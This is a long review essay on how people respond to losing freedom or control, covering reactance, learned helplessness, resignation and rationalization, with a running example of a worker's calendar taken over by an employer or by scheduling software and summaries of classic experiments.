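# Resistance or Resignation: How People Respond to Losing Freedom and Control

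## What are reactance, helplessness and resignation, and how do they differ?

Reactance, learned helplessness and resignation are responses to losing a choice or losing influence over what happens. Reactance is the urge to get a lost freedom back. Helplessness and resignation are both forms of giving up, but for different reasons. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966, and research on helplessness began at about the same time with experiments on dogs. Research on resignation is more scattered, and much of it concerns employees who have stopped speaking up and internet users who want control of their data but think they cannot have it. These bodies of work lead to different, and in places opposite, predictions about what a person will do after a given loss.

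In one scenario, an employer suddenly removes a worker's right to edit a calendar the worker has always managed. The worker comes in on Monday to find the edit button greyed out and a central office scheduling the meetings.

In the other version, scheduling software takes over the calendar gradually, over eighteen months, rather than on a single Monday. At first it only suggests meeting times. Some months later it books them, and later still it declines some invitations on the worker's behalf. The worker personally switches on each feature because it saves a little time. By the end, the two workers' calendars may look much alike, and neither worker decides much of what is on them. But they reached that point in very different ways, and the second worker can still, at least in principle, switch everything off.

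### Freedom and control

Freedom means having a choice, while control means being able to affect the outcome. People treat the two as the same in everyday speech and in some of the research. Botti, Iyengar and McGill (2022), in *Choice freedom*, illustrate the difference with the television game show "Let's Make a Deal". A contestant may pick any of three doors but does not know whether a door hides a car or a goat. The contestant is entirely free to choose but has almost no control over the prize. If the doors were open, the contestant would have both freedom and control.

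Control has a more exact definition. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, compare two probabilities, that of an outcome if one acts and that of the same outcome if one does not. The difference between them is the contingency:

contingency = P(outcome, given the act) − P(outcome, without the act)

Suppose that Thursday afternoon stays free in nine weeks out of ten when the worker blocks it out, and in two weeks out of ten otherwise. The contingency is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which is a lot of control. Now suppose that colleagues' software starts booking straight over the block, so that the afternoon stays free in two weeks out of ten either way. The contingency has dropped to zero, although nobody has touched the edit button. The worker has kept the freedom to block out Thursdays and lost the control that made it worth having. (Strictly, a person lacks control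 only if the difference is zero for every act open to them. A worker who can ring the organiser and get the meeting moved still has some.)

People can also affect an outcome without having a choice about what they do. Suppose the employer orders the worker to decline every Thursday meeting or be reprimanded. Declining keeps the afternoon clear, but the worker has no say in whether to do it. Deci and Ryan (1987) made the general point that people can see that outcomes depend on their behaviour without acting autonomously. Gural, in *Choice making and difference making in the perception of control*, calls having a say "choice-making" and affecting the outcome "difference-making".

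The overnight change takes away freedom and control at once. The slow one is harder to classify. The freedom remains as a switch in a settings menu, but each new feature reduces the share of the week that depends on what the worker does. The worker may not feel this loss. Botti and colleagues argue that people can keep their sense of control after yielding decisions to a benevolent proxy, provided that yielding felt like their own choice. That feeling may persist well after the worker's actions have stopped affecting the outcome.

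### What each theory predicts for the worker

Reactance is the motivation to restore a freedom that a person believes they have and sees threatened or removed. According to *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), it requires that the person know of the freedom and feel capable of exercising it. The person need not have wanted the freedom much, so a worker who always found scheduling boring can still bristle when the scheduling button is greyed out. According to *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, 2015), the strength of the reaction depends on how important the freedom is and how large the threat seems.

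The prediction for the overnight version is that the worker will get angry, think worse of the employer, value self-scheduling more than before, and try to get it back, perhaps by demanding the button's return or by arranging meetings in the corridor.

The slow version is less clear. In theory, people can react against a change they made themselves. Steindl and colleagues include "internal" threats, which arise when people choose one option and thereby reject others. A benefit can also provoke reactance, since people can feel a favour as a threat if it comes with pressure to return it. But reactance requires the worker to see a loss, and someone who has just switched on a time-saving feature may see only the time saved.

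Learned helplessness is passivity that follows bad events a person could not control and that carries over to situations they could control. Both halves of the definition matter. Imagine that the overnight worker spends months appealing against badly placed meetings and fails every time. Then the employer gives the button back. A helpless worker leaves it alone, and may also stop asking for things in other parts of the job where asking would work. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, likewise stress that the person perceives no control even though control may still be possible. (What exactly such a person or animal has learned is a matter on which the theory's founders have changed their minds.)

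The theory barely applies to the slow version as long as the assistant's bookings are tolerable, because there is no series of bad events. It becomes more relevant if the worker keeps correcting the assistant and it keeps making the same mistakes.

Resignation is ceasing to resist a loss one still dislikes, because resistance seems futile or not worth it. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) use the term for people who want to control the information that companies hold about them but feel unable to, and they call this response rational. A resigned worker may likewise be right that the employer will not give in, or that a fight would use up goodwill the worker needs for something else. Because resignation rests on a judgement of the situation, it ought to end when the situation changes, whereas helplessness continues after the change.

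Some researchers don't draw this distinction. When employees keep quiet because they think speaking up is useless, the literature calls it "acquiescent silence". In *Voice in the Void*, Andrieu, Milhabet and colleagues (2024) argue that this silence is a case of learned helplessness, built up over repeated failures to be heard, and they list a dozen earlier papers that draw much the same parallel. They also describe helplessness as deeper than resigned passivity, a depression-like state that can affect the rest of a person's life. By the definitions above, however, acquiescent silence is helplessness only if employees stay silent after speaking up has begun to work. If a manager really does ignore every suggestion, an employee who keeps quiet has so far only judged the manager accurately.

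A fourth response, rationalization, changes the preference itself. People come to view a restriction more favourably, or the lost freedom as less valuable, because the restriction is in place or certain. The overnight worker, told that the decision is final, may begin to find that editing the calendar was always a nuisance. Reactance would make the same worker value editing it more. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) propose that people rationalize a restriction that is absolute, meaning complete, certain and permanent, and react against one that leaves some doubt. On this account, the worker in the slow version has no obvious reason to rationalize, because a feature with an off switch is hardly an absolute restriction. But there may be no obvious restriction to react against either.

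### Five reasons for keeping quiet

Employees who don't complain about the new calendar may still be unhappy with it. In *Employee silence*, Pinder and Harlos (2001) argued against treating silence as little more than inactive endorsement. They used "acquiescence" for one form of silence and distinguished it from "quiescence", the uncomfortable, deliberate silence of someone who knows that the treatment is unjust. In a broader sense, acquiescence is any outward absence of resistance, which has at least five possible causes.

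Helplessness and resignation are two of them. A third is approval, where the worker thinks the new arrangement is better. A fourth is not noticing the restriction. The worker may never have learned that the assistant declines invitations, or may know it without thinking of it as a restriction. In *Response to restrictive policies*, Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) report favourable reactions to restrictive policies when nothing drew attention to the restrictiveness. The fifth is delegation, which means willingly letting another person or a system decide, with or without a usable right to take the decision back. Unlike a worker who approves, one who delegates may have no opinion on how the assistant does the job and just prefer to spend the time on other things.

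To an observer, all five look like a worker who does nothing. The most useful single observation is what the worker does when taking control back becomes easy, for example through a large button on the calendar's front page, but it does not settle every case.

| Cause | What the worker feels | When taking control back becomes easy | What else would give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helplessness | Unhappy, and convinced that nothing they do matters | Leaves the button alone | Also passive in other tasks where effort plainly pays |
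| Resignation | Dislikes the arrangement, sees no point in a fight | Presses it | Stays active wherever the odds look better |
| Approval | Prefers the arrangement | Leaves the button alone | Picks the same arrangement when asked to choose afresh |
| Not noticing | Nothing in particular | Sees no reason to press it | Begins to respond, one way or another, once someone points out the change |
| Willing delegation | Content to have the matter off their hands | Leaves the button alone while results are good | Steps in after a bad mistake, or for a meeting that matters |

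The button identifies resignation fairly well but does poorly on the rest, since the worker would leave it unpressed under four of the five causes. People also tend to stay with the existing option, mainly from inertia, and Botti and colleagues note that this tendency grows as the choice gets harder. An unpressed button is therefore weak evidence of approval. It would be better to make the worker choose between running the calendar and leaving it to the assistant, with neither option preselected.

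Even a worker who actively chooses the assistant may have come to like it only after concluding that it was there to stay. Telling approval from rationalization requires knowing what the worker thought beforehand. The restriction cannot have produced a good opinion the worker already held, but if the opinion first appeared in the week the employer declared the matter closed, rationalization is the more likely explanation.

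Reactance, helplessness and resignation do not cover every response to losing freedom or control. Andrieu and colleagues describe employees who say nothing because they fear the consequences for themselves or want to protect colleagues. Some of this silence is resignation, because the employee expects speaking up to do too much harm. But a frightened employee has not necessarily stopped resisting, and may be looking for a quieter way to change things. Such an employee would still object in an anonymous vote.

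One worker can also fit several rows at once. The worker with the scheduling assistant may approve of the times it suggests, have delegated routine bookings to it, and not know that last month it declined an invitation they would have liked to accept. Asking whether this worker "accepts" the assistant therefore combines at least three questions.

### Feeling, acting and getting control back

People's feelings, their actions, and whether those actions restore control can vary independently. The overnight worker may be furious and do nothing, or may complain to colleagues every day at lunch. Under the definition that Pinder and Harlos use, the worker who complains at lunch is still silent, because the complaints never reach anyone with the power to act on them. People can also act on reactance without regaining what they lost. Rosenberg and colleagues describe indirect restoration, in which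 people watch or encourage others who do the forbidden thing. A worker who cheers on a colleague's refusal to use the new system may feel better, but the central office still schedules the meetings. Another worker, with no strong feelings about the change, may regain control of the calendar by spending two minutes in the settings menu.

In the slow version, having an off switch may be less reassuring than that last case suggests. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) describes Brehm's later account of motivation, in which reactance is weakest when restoring the freedom is either impossible or very easy. If so, a worker who can switch the assistant off at any time will feel little urge to do it, because it is so easy. Once eighteen months of habits and other people's schedules depend on the assistant, switching it off is hard, but by then the worker may no longer think of the calendar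 as theirs to run. People feel a loss relative to their expected freedom, meaning the choices they currently believe are theirs to make, and that belief can change along with the software.

Reactance theory was developed for cases like the greyed-out button on Monday morning. But people can also lose decisions to someone or something else in many small, convenient steps, and some AI risk scenarios describe whole societies losing control this way. When that happens, are people most likely to show reactance, give up in one of the two ways, change their minds about what they lost, or not respond at all because they never felt a loss?

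## When do people push back against the loss of a freedom?

Brehm's theory describes four steps. A person believes a choice is theirs to make, something threatens that choice or takes it away, the person feels an urge to get it back, and they act on that urge. *When Visual Communication Backfires* presents the steps as causally ordered, so without the first, none of the others should follow.

*New Directions in Reactance Research* explains that reactance theory assumes only that people see themselves as having specific freedoms, not that they feel free in every situation. A commuter who feels free to choose the route to work but not the starting time may therefore resent a closed road more than a nine o'clock start.

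Schau (1971), in *The Relationship of Dogmatism and Internal-External Control to Psychological Reactance*, gives the example of a ten-year-old boy who cannot decide between an overnight trip with a friend's family and a baseball game with his own. His parents tell him he has to go to the game. Although he might have chosen the game himself a minute earlier, reactance theory predicts that he will protest, say he had been looking forward to the trip all week, and add that he never really cared about the game.

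The boy's parents eliminated his freedom to go on the trip. Brehm calls it a threat when something limits a freedom without removing it. Persuasion counts as a threat because someone who is visibly trying to change your mind puts pressure on your freedom to think otherwise. The cause of a lost or threatened freedom can also be impersonal, such as a delivery that never arrives.

### What makes reactance stronger

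Reactance should grow with the importance of the freedom. In Brehm's account, a freedom matters more when nothing else would meet the same need, so taking away someone's lunch should provoke more reactance if no other food is available.

Schau tested whether people react more strongly when the threatened freedom is more important to them. In the study, 192 psychology students rated the first five class periods of the day from 1 to 100, then again two weeks later. Before the second round, about half of them heard a rumour that the college might drop the second period so that staff could hold meetings. These students' ratings of the second period gained more than those of the other students, which indicates greater reactance. But students who had liked the period more at first did not react more strongly. This was a fairly weak test of importance, since Schau had picked the second period precisely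 because students neither loved nor hated it, and students may like a class hour without needing it. Laurin and colleagues provide better evidence. When they told students that a lower city speed limit was likely but not certain, frequent drivers turned against the idea, while those who seldom drove hardly reacted.

Reactance should also be stronger when a larger share of a person's freedoms is under threat. A tenant choosing among three flats should mind losing one more than a tenant choosing among thirty. The evidence for this is thin. *Don't Tread on Me* cites one experiment from 1970 that supports it, one from 1975 that does not, and little since.

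A threat can also imply further threats. If a manager picks the restaurant for one team lunch, the team loses one choice, but if the manager seems to be taking over lunches for good, the team's later choices are threatened too. Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, argued that a threat that implies others should arouse more reactance. A master's thesis at Memorial University of Newfoundland, *The effect of implied threats to behavioural freedoms*, reports two experiments that used their procedure. Participants moved moderately away from the message in every condition, but the main analysis did not support the idea that the number of implied threats mattered.

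How strongly people push back also depends on their state of mind. *Don't Tread on Me* describes experiments by Rosenberg and Siegel in which people who felt safe and certain beforehand reacted most strongly to a controlling message, while people who felt uncertain reacted no more to it than to a supportive one. Some people also seem quicker than others to see threats to their freedom. In a study of COVID-19 vaccination, a message that called the vaccine mandatory aroused more reactance than one that called it voluntary, but only among people with this tendency. Psychologists disagree about whether questionnaires for this tendency measure a distinct personality trait or just a tendency to feel bad.

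### What people do about it

The simplest response is direct restoration, or doing the forbidden thing. *Don't Tread on Me* gives the example of American college students under 21, who drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. Warnings can have a similar effect. According to *Observing the restriction of another person*, labels that warn of violent content make people more interested in watching.

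Besides cheering on others who do the forbidden thing, people can restore their freedom indirectly by resisting the same authority on another matter. For example, a student who can't get served may refuse an unrelated request. People may also call the source of the threat incompetent or unfair. Finally, the lost option tends to become more attractive, as the overnight trip did for the boy.

Only direct restoration gives the person the original freedom back, but reactance does not always lead to open defiance. Sensenig and Brehm thought that in persuasion, reactance often only weakens the message's effect, because the message may also contain good arguments or come from an expert. Someone may feel reactance and still agree, but less than they otherwise would have.

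### Records and laundry detergent

A 1966 experiment is the classic demonstration that a lost option becomes more attractive. Brehm and three colleagues let participants choose one of four records as a gift, then removed the record that each participant had found third most attractive. According to Schau, the removal did not look like the fault of either the experimenter or the participant. Participants then rated the missing record more highly than before. The change is hard to attribute to disappointment, because they had lost only their third choice.

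The effect can continue after the freedom is restored. *When reactance effects persist despite restoration of freedom* reports two experiments with a similar design, in which 96 German secondary-school students faced losing two of their four records.

In *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory*, Mazis (1975) objected that laboratory studies of this kind took nothing important away from participants, who might also have responded as they thought the researchers wanted. A new law in Florida provided a more realistic test. On 1 January 1972, Dade County, which includes Miami, banned the sale, possession and use of laundry detergents containing phosphates. Seven to nine weeks later, interviewers questioned 76 women in Miami and 45 in Tampa, where phosphates were still legal. All had mainly used phosphate brands over the previous six months, and the two groups were similar in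 age, income and education.

The Miami women rated phosphate detergent higher than the Tampa women did on all seven qualities in the survey, with an average of about 8.7 out of 11 against 8.0. The difference was largest for cleaning in cold water (8.52 against 7.47) and negligible for gentleness. The Miami women were also less inclined to agree that government should play an important role in protecting water from pollution.

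These results fit the theory, but they don't prove much on their own. Nobody interviewed the women before the ban, so those in the two cities may already have differed. Mazis also notes that the Miami women had by then been using less effective phosphate-free products, which could have made the old detergent look good by comparison.

A comparison within Miami partly avoids this problem. One manufacturer had quickly brought out phosphate-free versions of all its detergents, so its customers could keep buying their usual brand. Other manufacturers took months, and their customers had to switch brands. Both groups had to use a new product, but those who switched had also lost their usual brand.

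| | Switchers (44 women) | Non-switchers (23 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of phosphate detergent, out of 11 | 8.6 | 8.7 |
| Average rating of phosphate-free detergent, out of 11 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Thought phosphate-free detergent cost more to use | 71% | 30% |
| Used more detergent per wash than before | 32% | 4% |

The switchers thought worse of the replacement than the non-switchers did, but no better of the banned product. Mazis suggests that the banned product's ratings had little room to rise because women in both cities already rated it highly. That is plausible, but brand loyalty might explain the pattern without any urge to restore a freedom, because people may distrust a brand they don't know.

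Some Miami households brought in detergent from neighbouring counties or had stocked up before the ban. Mazis made no prediction about their ratings, because they may already have been unusually fond of phosphates. But they were the people in the study who kept the freedom to use the old detergent.

### Anger plus negative thoughts

The researchers in the record and detergent studies inferred reactance from the ratings rather than measuring it directly. *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* explains that Brehm thought this was unavoidable. For decades, researchers disagreed about whether reactance was more like a thought or an emotion.

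In 2005, the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed a way to measure reactance. In a typical study, some participants read a message full of words such as "must" and "should", and others read one with words such as "perhaps" and "maybe". All of them then rate how irritated, angry, annoyed and aggravated they feel and list the thoughts they had while reading. Coders pick out the thoughts that argue against the message. Dillard and Shen compared several accounts of reactance, including that it consists only of anger, only of negative thoughts, or of both working separately. The account that fitted best treats anger and negative thoughts as intertwined parts of a single state.

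*Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* (Sittenthaler, Steindl and Jonas, 2015) describes a meta-analysis of 20 studies in which Stephen Rains again found that the intertwined account did best. There is still some dispute about how to measure the thoughts. Researchers can have coders rate them or ask participants to rate their own, and it is not obvious which is better.

Reactance theory holds that people first perceive a threat to their freedom and then feel reactance. In *Pushing Reactance Theory*, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025) tested this two-step process against its logical alternatives in an online experiment with 955 people, and the two-step version fitted the data best. Instead of the usual health messages, participants responded to someone who hinted at wanting advice. Those who thought the problem was within the other person's control perceived a greater threat to their own freedom,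 then felt more reactance, and then gave worse advice.

Controlling language arouses reactance, though the average effect is modest. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies and found a correlation of 0.20 between threatening language and reactance, so wording accounts for about 4% of the variation. The correlation was 0.21 for anger and 0.17 for negative thoughts, and both responses were associated with less persuasion. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 health studies with 10,658 participants. Its results were broadly in line with reactance theory, but effects differed considerably between studies, partly with participants' age and gender.

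Most of these studies measure how people respond to messages telling them what to do. A participant who reads a bossy leaflet about alcohol is still free to drink, whereas the Miami women could not lawfully buy their detergent at any shop in the county. The effect of 0.20 may not apply to a loss like theirs.

### Does a good reason help?

Brehm held that even a justified restriction arouses reactance. Sittenthaler and colleagues tested this with 57 students in Salzburg, who imagined phoning a landlord about a flat near the university. In one version, the landlord says students won't get the flat and hangs up. In another, he apologises and explains that he has had bad experiences with student tenants. In the control version, the student gets the flat.

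The explanation made almost no difference to what the students reported. On a five-point scale, they averaged 3.84 for reactance without the explanation and 3.78 with it, against 2.19 in the control group. Anger followed the same pattern (3.35, 3.19 and 2.00). They were also about equally willing to retaliate with or without the explanation, for example by posting a bad review of the landlord.

Their heart rates did differ. Students who got no explanation had faster heartbeats while they were still reading the story. Students who got one had heart rates similar to the control group's at that point, and their heart rates rose only later, as they answered questions about the landlord. Sittenthaler and colleagues conclude that a justified restriction sets off a slower process, in which people consider the reason and come up with arguments against it before they get worked up.

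That may be right, but the questions asked how far the landlord had restricted the student's freedom and how much pressure the student felt. The students who heard his apology might have let the matter go if nobody had asked. The study was also small, with about 19 people in each group, and the flat was imaginary.

Other research suggests that legitimacy affects what people do even if it doesn't affect how they feel. Sittenthaler and colleagues cite fairness research in which people more readily accept decisions from an authority they see as legitimate, and Schau cites a 1970 study in which pressure that seemed illegitimate led people to refuse a request outright. A tenant who thinks a landlord's rule is reasonable may be annoyed by it but follow it anyway.

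### Is reactance really a motivation?

Brehm defined reactance as a motivation, but the standard measure records anger and disagreement, and people can be angry without wanting to act. Schumpe and Leander write that the motivational part "largely remains a theoretical assumption". They add that the theory has no general account of the process that produces reactance, and that two reviews covering more than fifty years of research reached similar conclusions. There is some indirect evidence of motivation, such as the finding that people pay more attention to information that would help them go against a message.

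One answer comes from motivational intensity theory, which Brehm helped develop later, in the 1980s. Reactance is weakest when a freedom is very easy or impossible to restore. Between those extremes, people try harder as the goal gets harder to reach, until it is no longer worth the effort. The more important the goal, the more difficulty they will accept before they stop.

Someone in Miami who wants the old detergent can get it with almost no effort if a neighbour has a spare box. If the nearest supply is in the next county, the person has to care enough to drive there. If every county in the country has banned phosphates and the shops have thrown out their stock, the person can't get it and should stop trying. Someone who cares less about clean laundry would give up earlier, perhaps at the thought of the drive.

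*Don't Tread on Me* cites 1988 research in which people were more motivated to regain a freedom when doing so looked moderately difficult than when it looked impossible. The theory also helps with the measurement problem because effort causes physical changes, which is partly why Sittenthaler and colleagues measured heart rate.

But motivational intensity theory seems to conflict with Brehm's original claim that eliminating a freedom arouses reactance, because trying to restore a freedom that is gone for good should be pointless. Laurin and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two by pointing out that participants in the record study could still buy the record in a shop after the experimenters removed it from the gifts. On this reading, much of the evidence for reactance to lost freedoms comes from losses that people could still reverse or get around, and a loss that is certain and final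 may lead people to change their preferences instead.

Schumpe and Leander give a different answer, based on goal systems theory. It treats the mind as a network that links goals to the means of reaching them. The stronger the link, the more useful the means seems for the goal. The theory assumes that each means has a limited amount of link strength, so something that serves two goals seems less useful for either one. Something that serves one goal and harms another seems more useful for the goal it serves. Their example is chocolate chip ice cream, which seems more enjoyable the worse it seems for one's diet. Similarly, a teenager who wants to follow the house rules may find drugs at a party more tempting because the rules forbid them.

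This would explain why forbidden things appeal to people, but it explains less well why merely unavailable things do. Choosing the missing record would not have broken any rule or harmed any obvious goal, yet the record still became more attractive.

Goal systems theory also predicts that a substitute will reduce the appeal of the original if it serves the same goal. Schumpe and colleagues showed environmental activists a video of a group that blocked the road to a construction site and clashed with police. Activists who also saw a video of peaceful demonstrations and negotiations were less interested in joining the confrontational group. Schumpe and colleagues did not measure reactance in this experiment, but another researcher did in a separate study, and found that readers of a threatening message about skin cancer felt less reactance when it offered two ways to protect themselves, sunscreen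 or protective clothing, than when it offered only one.

If people want a sense of autonomy, the substitute for a lost freedom can be unrelated to that freedom. In another set of experiments, Schumpe and colleagues let some participants express an opinion about one advertisement before they saw a second. These participants felt less reactance to the second advertisement and liked the product more. Research on American gun owners suggests the same. After failing a cognitive task that had nothing to do with guns, they became more supportive of expansive rights to carry them.

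These findings support the view that reactance is a motivation, since people behave as if they have a need that one act can satisfy in place of another. They also suggest that if people find another way to exercise choice, reactance can fade even when the lost freedom is not restored.

### When the theory predicts no reactance

People should not show reactance over a freedom they never thought they had. They may still want the thing very much, but they have no lost freedom to restore. For example, in *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value*, Worchel, Lee and Adewole (1975) found that participants valued cookies more when the cookies had been plentiful and then became scarce than when they had been scarce from the start.

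Disliking being pushed around may not always depend on believing that one has a freedom. Schau describes research on mice that would run in a motorised wheel for long periods if they had started it themselves, but stopped it within seconds if the experimenter had started it. Beliefs about freedom seem unlikely to explain the mice's behaviour, and some human resistance may be equally simple.

People should also show little or no reactance when the freedom is unimportant to them. Sensenig and Brehm noted that people who care little about an issue place little value on being free to hold any particular view of it. Openly trying to influence people can even succeed when the issue is unimportant to them, as it sometimes did in experiments from the mid-1960s that Schau cites.

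Finally, people have to perceive the loss. The Miami women who could keep buying their usual brand had also lost phosphates, but they minded the replacement less than those who switched brands. People may also mind less when they give up choices for convenience, as the worker with the scheduling assistant did, or when they don't recognise that they are being influenced. *Don't Tread on Me* describes a study that compared a television drama about teenage pregnancy with a news programme on the same subject. Women who watched the drama had less of a sense that anyone was trying to persuade them, felt less reactance, and came away with stronger intentions to practise safe sex.

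## When do people stop trying to keep control?

Reactance theory is about people who still think they have a choice. Research on learned helplessness began in the 1960s, when two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania noticed by accident that dogs that had received electric shocks they could do nothing about often didn't try to escape later shocks, and failed to learn a very simple way to do so. Two other students in the same laboratory, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, set out to discover why.

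The shocks themselves might have harmed the dogs, whether or not the dogs could control them. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) describes a 1967 experiment in which the two researchers tested this possibility with three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the first group hung in a hammock and could end each shock by pressing a panel with their noses. Each dog in the second, "yoked" group got exactly the same shocks as a partner in the first, but pressing the panel did nothing. The third group got no shocks. Whatever a yoked dog did, the shock was equally likely to end, so the contingency was zero.

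A day later, each dog went into a box where it could end a shock by jumping over a barrier. The dogs that had controlled their earlier shocks and the dogs that had received none learned to jump, but six of the eight yoked dogs never escaped. Since the yoked dogs and their partners had received identical shocks, the difference must have come from whether the dogs could control them.

Between 1965 and 1969, researchers studied about 150 dogs that had received inescapable shocks. About two thirds failed to learn to escape later shocks by jumping a barrier. The rest seemed completely normal, and none fell in between. The helpless dogs were physically able to jump. They sometimes crossed the barrier between trials, and even after sitting through repeated shocks, they often leapt across when someone opened the door at the end of the session. Rats were harder to make helpless. After inescapable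 shocks, they still learned to end a shock by pressing a bar once, but failed when they had to press it three times.

Maier and Seligman concluded that the dogs had learned that nothing they did affected the shocks, and expected the same in the new box. This expectation gave them less reason to try. It also made it harder for them to learn from a success, because a dog that jumped the barrier might not connect the jump with the end of the shock. Dogs that had first learned to control shocks did not become passive when they later received shocks they could not escape, an effect Seligman and Maier called immunization.

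### Noise, puzzles and anagrams

Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, tried a milder version on 96 students. Some students heard 45 bursts of a loud tone and could stop each one by pressing a button four times. Others heard the same bursts, but their button did nothing. Other students worked on puzzles in which they had to guess which feature of a pattern, such as a square border, the experimenter had picked. For some, there was no right answer, and the experimenter said "correct" or "incorrect" on a fixed schedule. Comparison groups just listened to the tones or looked at the puzzles.

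Everyone then got a task they could do, either stopping a tone by sliding a knob or solving 20 anagrams that were all scrambled in the same order. This made four experiments with 24 students each.

| First task | Second task | Did an uncontrollable first task impair the second? |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Tone | Yes |
| Puzzles | Tone | Yes |
| Tone | Anagrams | Mostly. Students solved fewer anagrams and took longer, but were not reliably slower to spot the pattern |
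| Puzzles | Anagrams | Not after three insoluble puzzles, but yes after four, when Hiroto and Seligman repeated the experiment |

The second and third rows matter most because they count against critics' suggestion that the shocked animals had learned some movement, or a habit of keeping still, that later got in the way of jumping. A hand habit learned from a useless button would not make anagrams harder.

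However, each group had only eight students, and Hiroto and Seligman replaced six who failed to solve the soluble puzzles. The students who remained in those groups may have been better than average at such tasks, although this would not affect the comparison with students who had only looked. Students in the different groups also reported trying equally hard on the second task, whereas the theory holds that helpless people try less. They may not have wanted to admit to slacking, or the harm may have been mainly to their learning. Hiroto and Seligman also noted that the students saw both tasks as parts of one experiment, so it was unclear whether any helplessness would continue outside the laboratory.

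### How people explain their failure

People, presumably unlike dogs, wonder why their actions don't work. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978) argued in *Learned Helplessness in Humans* that people's answers determine how far the passivity spreads. In this version of the theory, a person first notices that their actions make no difference, then finds an explanation. They use that explanation to form an expectation about the future, and the expectation produces the passivity.

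Explanations differ in three ways. A cause can be global, affecting many parts of life, or specific to one. It can be stable or temporary. It can also be internal, if it applies to the person more than to their peers, or external, if others would have failed too. Abramson and colleagues give the example of a student who does badly on the mathematics part of an entrance exam and has to take the verbal part an hour later.

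| The student's explanation | Verbal test, an hour later | Mathematics retake, months later | Self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not intelligent" | Passive | Passive | Falls |
| "I'm exhausted" | Passive | Not necessarily passive | Falls |
| "I'm no good at maths" | Not necessarily passive | Passive | Falls |
| "They set unfair maths tests" | Not necessarily passive | Passive | Unaffected |
| "It's Friday the 13th" | Passive | Not necessarily passive | Unaffected |

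The same reasoning applies to a worker whose scheduling assistant keeps ignoring corrections. If the worker thinks the assistant is bad at scheduling recurring meetings, they may stop correcting those. But if they think they are hopeless with software, they may stop trying to change the settings in any program.

Abramson and colleagues also describe a father who does everything he can to save a child with leukaemia and eventually concludes that nobody can help. They count this as helplessness because their definition does not require the belief to be false. By the definitions above, the father is resigned, because he has correctly judged that further effort would achieve nothing. He would be helpless if he then failed to act when he could make a difference.

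Some evidence suggests that how people explain failure matters. *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* reports an experiment in which depressed people did much better on anagrams when they blamed an earlier failure on the difficulty of the problems rather than on their own incompetence. This fits the 1978 theory, because the difficulty of one set of problems is both a specific cause and an external one. But the experiment doesn't show whether people did better because the cause was specific or because it was external.

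The revised theory can explain why some people become passive and others don't, but this flexibility makes it easy to fit to results after they are known. To test it fairly, researchers have to measure how people explain failure before those people fail. Song and Vilares (2021), in *Assessing the relationship between the human learned helplessness depression model and anhedonia*, point out that the theory is also very hard to test on animals because it is about explanations, so human and animal research became more separate after 1978.

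### Is passivity learned at all?

In 2016, Maier and Seligman reversed the central claim of their theory. They had thought that animals learn they have no control and become passive as a result. They now think that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged bad events. In their view, animals learn that they do have control, and this stops the passivity from developing. Baratta and colleagues, including Maier and Seligman, restated the new account in 2023.

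The 1967 results fit both versions. The yoked dogs may have been passive because they had learned that the panel was useless, or because, unlike their partners, they had never learned that anything worked. Behaviour alone could not show which version was right, and the evidence for the reversal comes from studies of rat brains.

In these experiments, rats receive shocks to the tail, and some can end each shock by turning a wheel. Long exposure to shock strongly activates brainstem cells that release serotonin, which makes the rats passive later. Activating these cells with a drug also makes rats passive later, even without any shock. But when a rat learns that the wheel works, a region in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, detects this and reduces the activity of the brainstem cells.

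Two experiments support this account. In the first, researchers switched off the prefrontal region in rats that could stop the shocks by turning the wheel. The rats learned to do this as quickly as usual, but later failed to escape in a new box, like rats that had never had control. In the second, researchers activated the region in rats that could not stop the shocks, and these rats later escaped normally. The rats' later behaviour therefore depended on whether the prefrontal region had been active, not on whether they had been in control.

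The reversal also explains why passivity after inescapable shock lasts only two or three days in animals, which would be oddly short if the animals had learned it. The brainstem cells stay oversensitive for about that long. The benefits of control last much longer. Adolescent rats that had controlled their shocks still had some protection against inescapable shock as adults, eight weeks later.

All the evidence about these circuits comes from rats, and most of it from males. Female rats learned to turn the wheel as well as males did, but control did not protect them. They seemed to turn it out of habit, using a different brain system from the one that tracks whether an action causes an outcome. When researchers shifted females towards the system that tracks outcomes, control protected them too. Baratta and colleagues say nobody knows whether humans have a similar sex difference.

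Studies of people provide evidence that uncontrollable events can make them passive, but the claim that this passivity is unlearned depends on studies of rats. In Hiroto and Seligman's study, some of the students who had failed at a few card puzzles then did badly at stopping a noise. Failing at a few puzzles is hardly prolonged suffering, and it seems unlikely to have set off the same response as dozens of electric shocks. The older idea, that people come to expect failure, may still explain results like these better.

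### Lack of control or lack of reward?

When people lose control, their efforts usually pay off less often, and either change might make them stop trying. In 2014, Teodorescu and Erev tried to separate the two causes with a game for 120 students. Each student had 100 turns on a grid of 120 keys. Students lost one point each time they tried a new key, but sometimes won eleven. They lost nothing by pressing an old key, and normally won nothing.

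Half of the students had no control during the first 50 turns. They won only when a partner in the other group won, whichever key they pressed themselves. From turn 51, they played by the same rules as everyone else.

When every new key won, students who had lacked control went back to trying new keys as soon as the rules changed. When only one new key in ten won, students in both groups largely gave up, and by the end were trying new keys on about 40% of turns. This was a mistake, but a small one, since a new key gained them only a tenth of a point on average (0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1).

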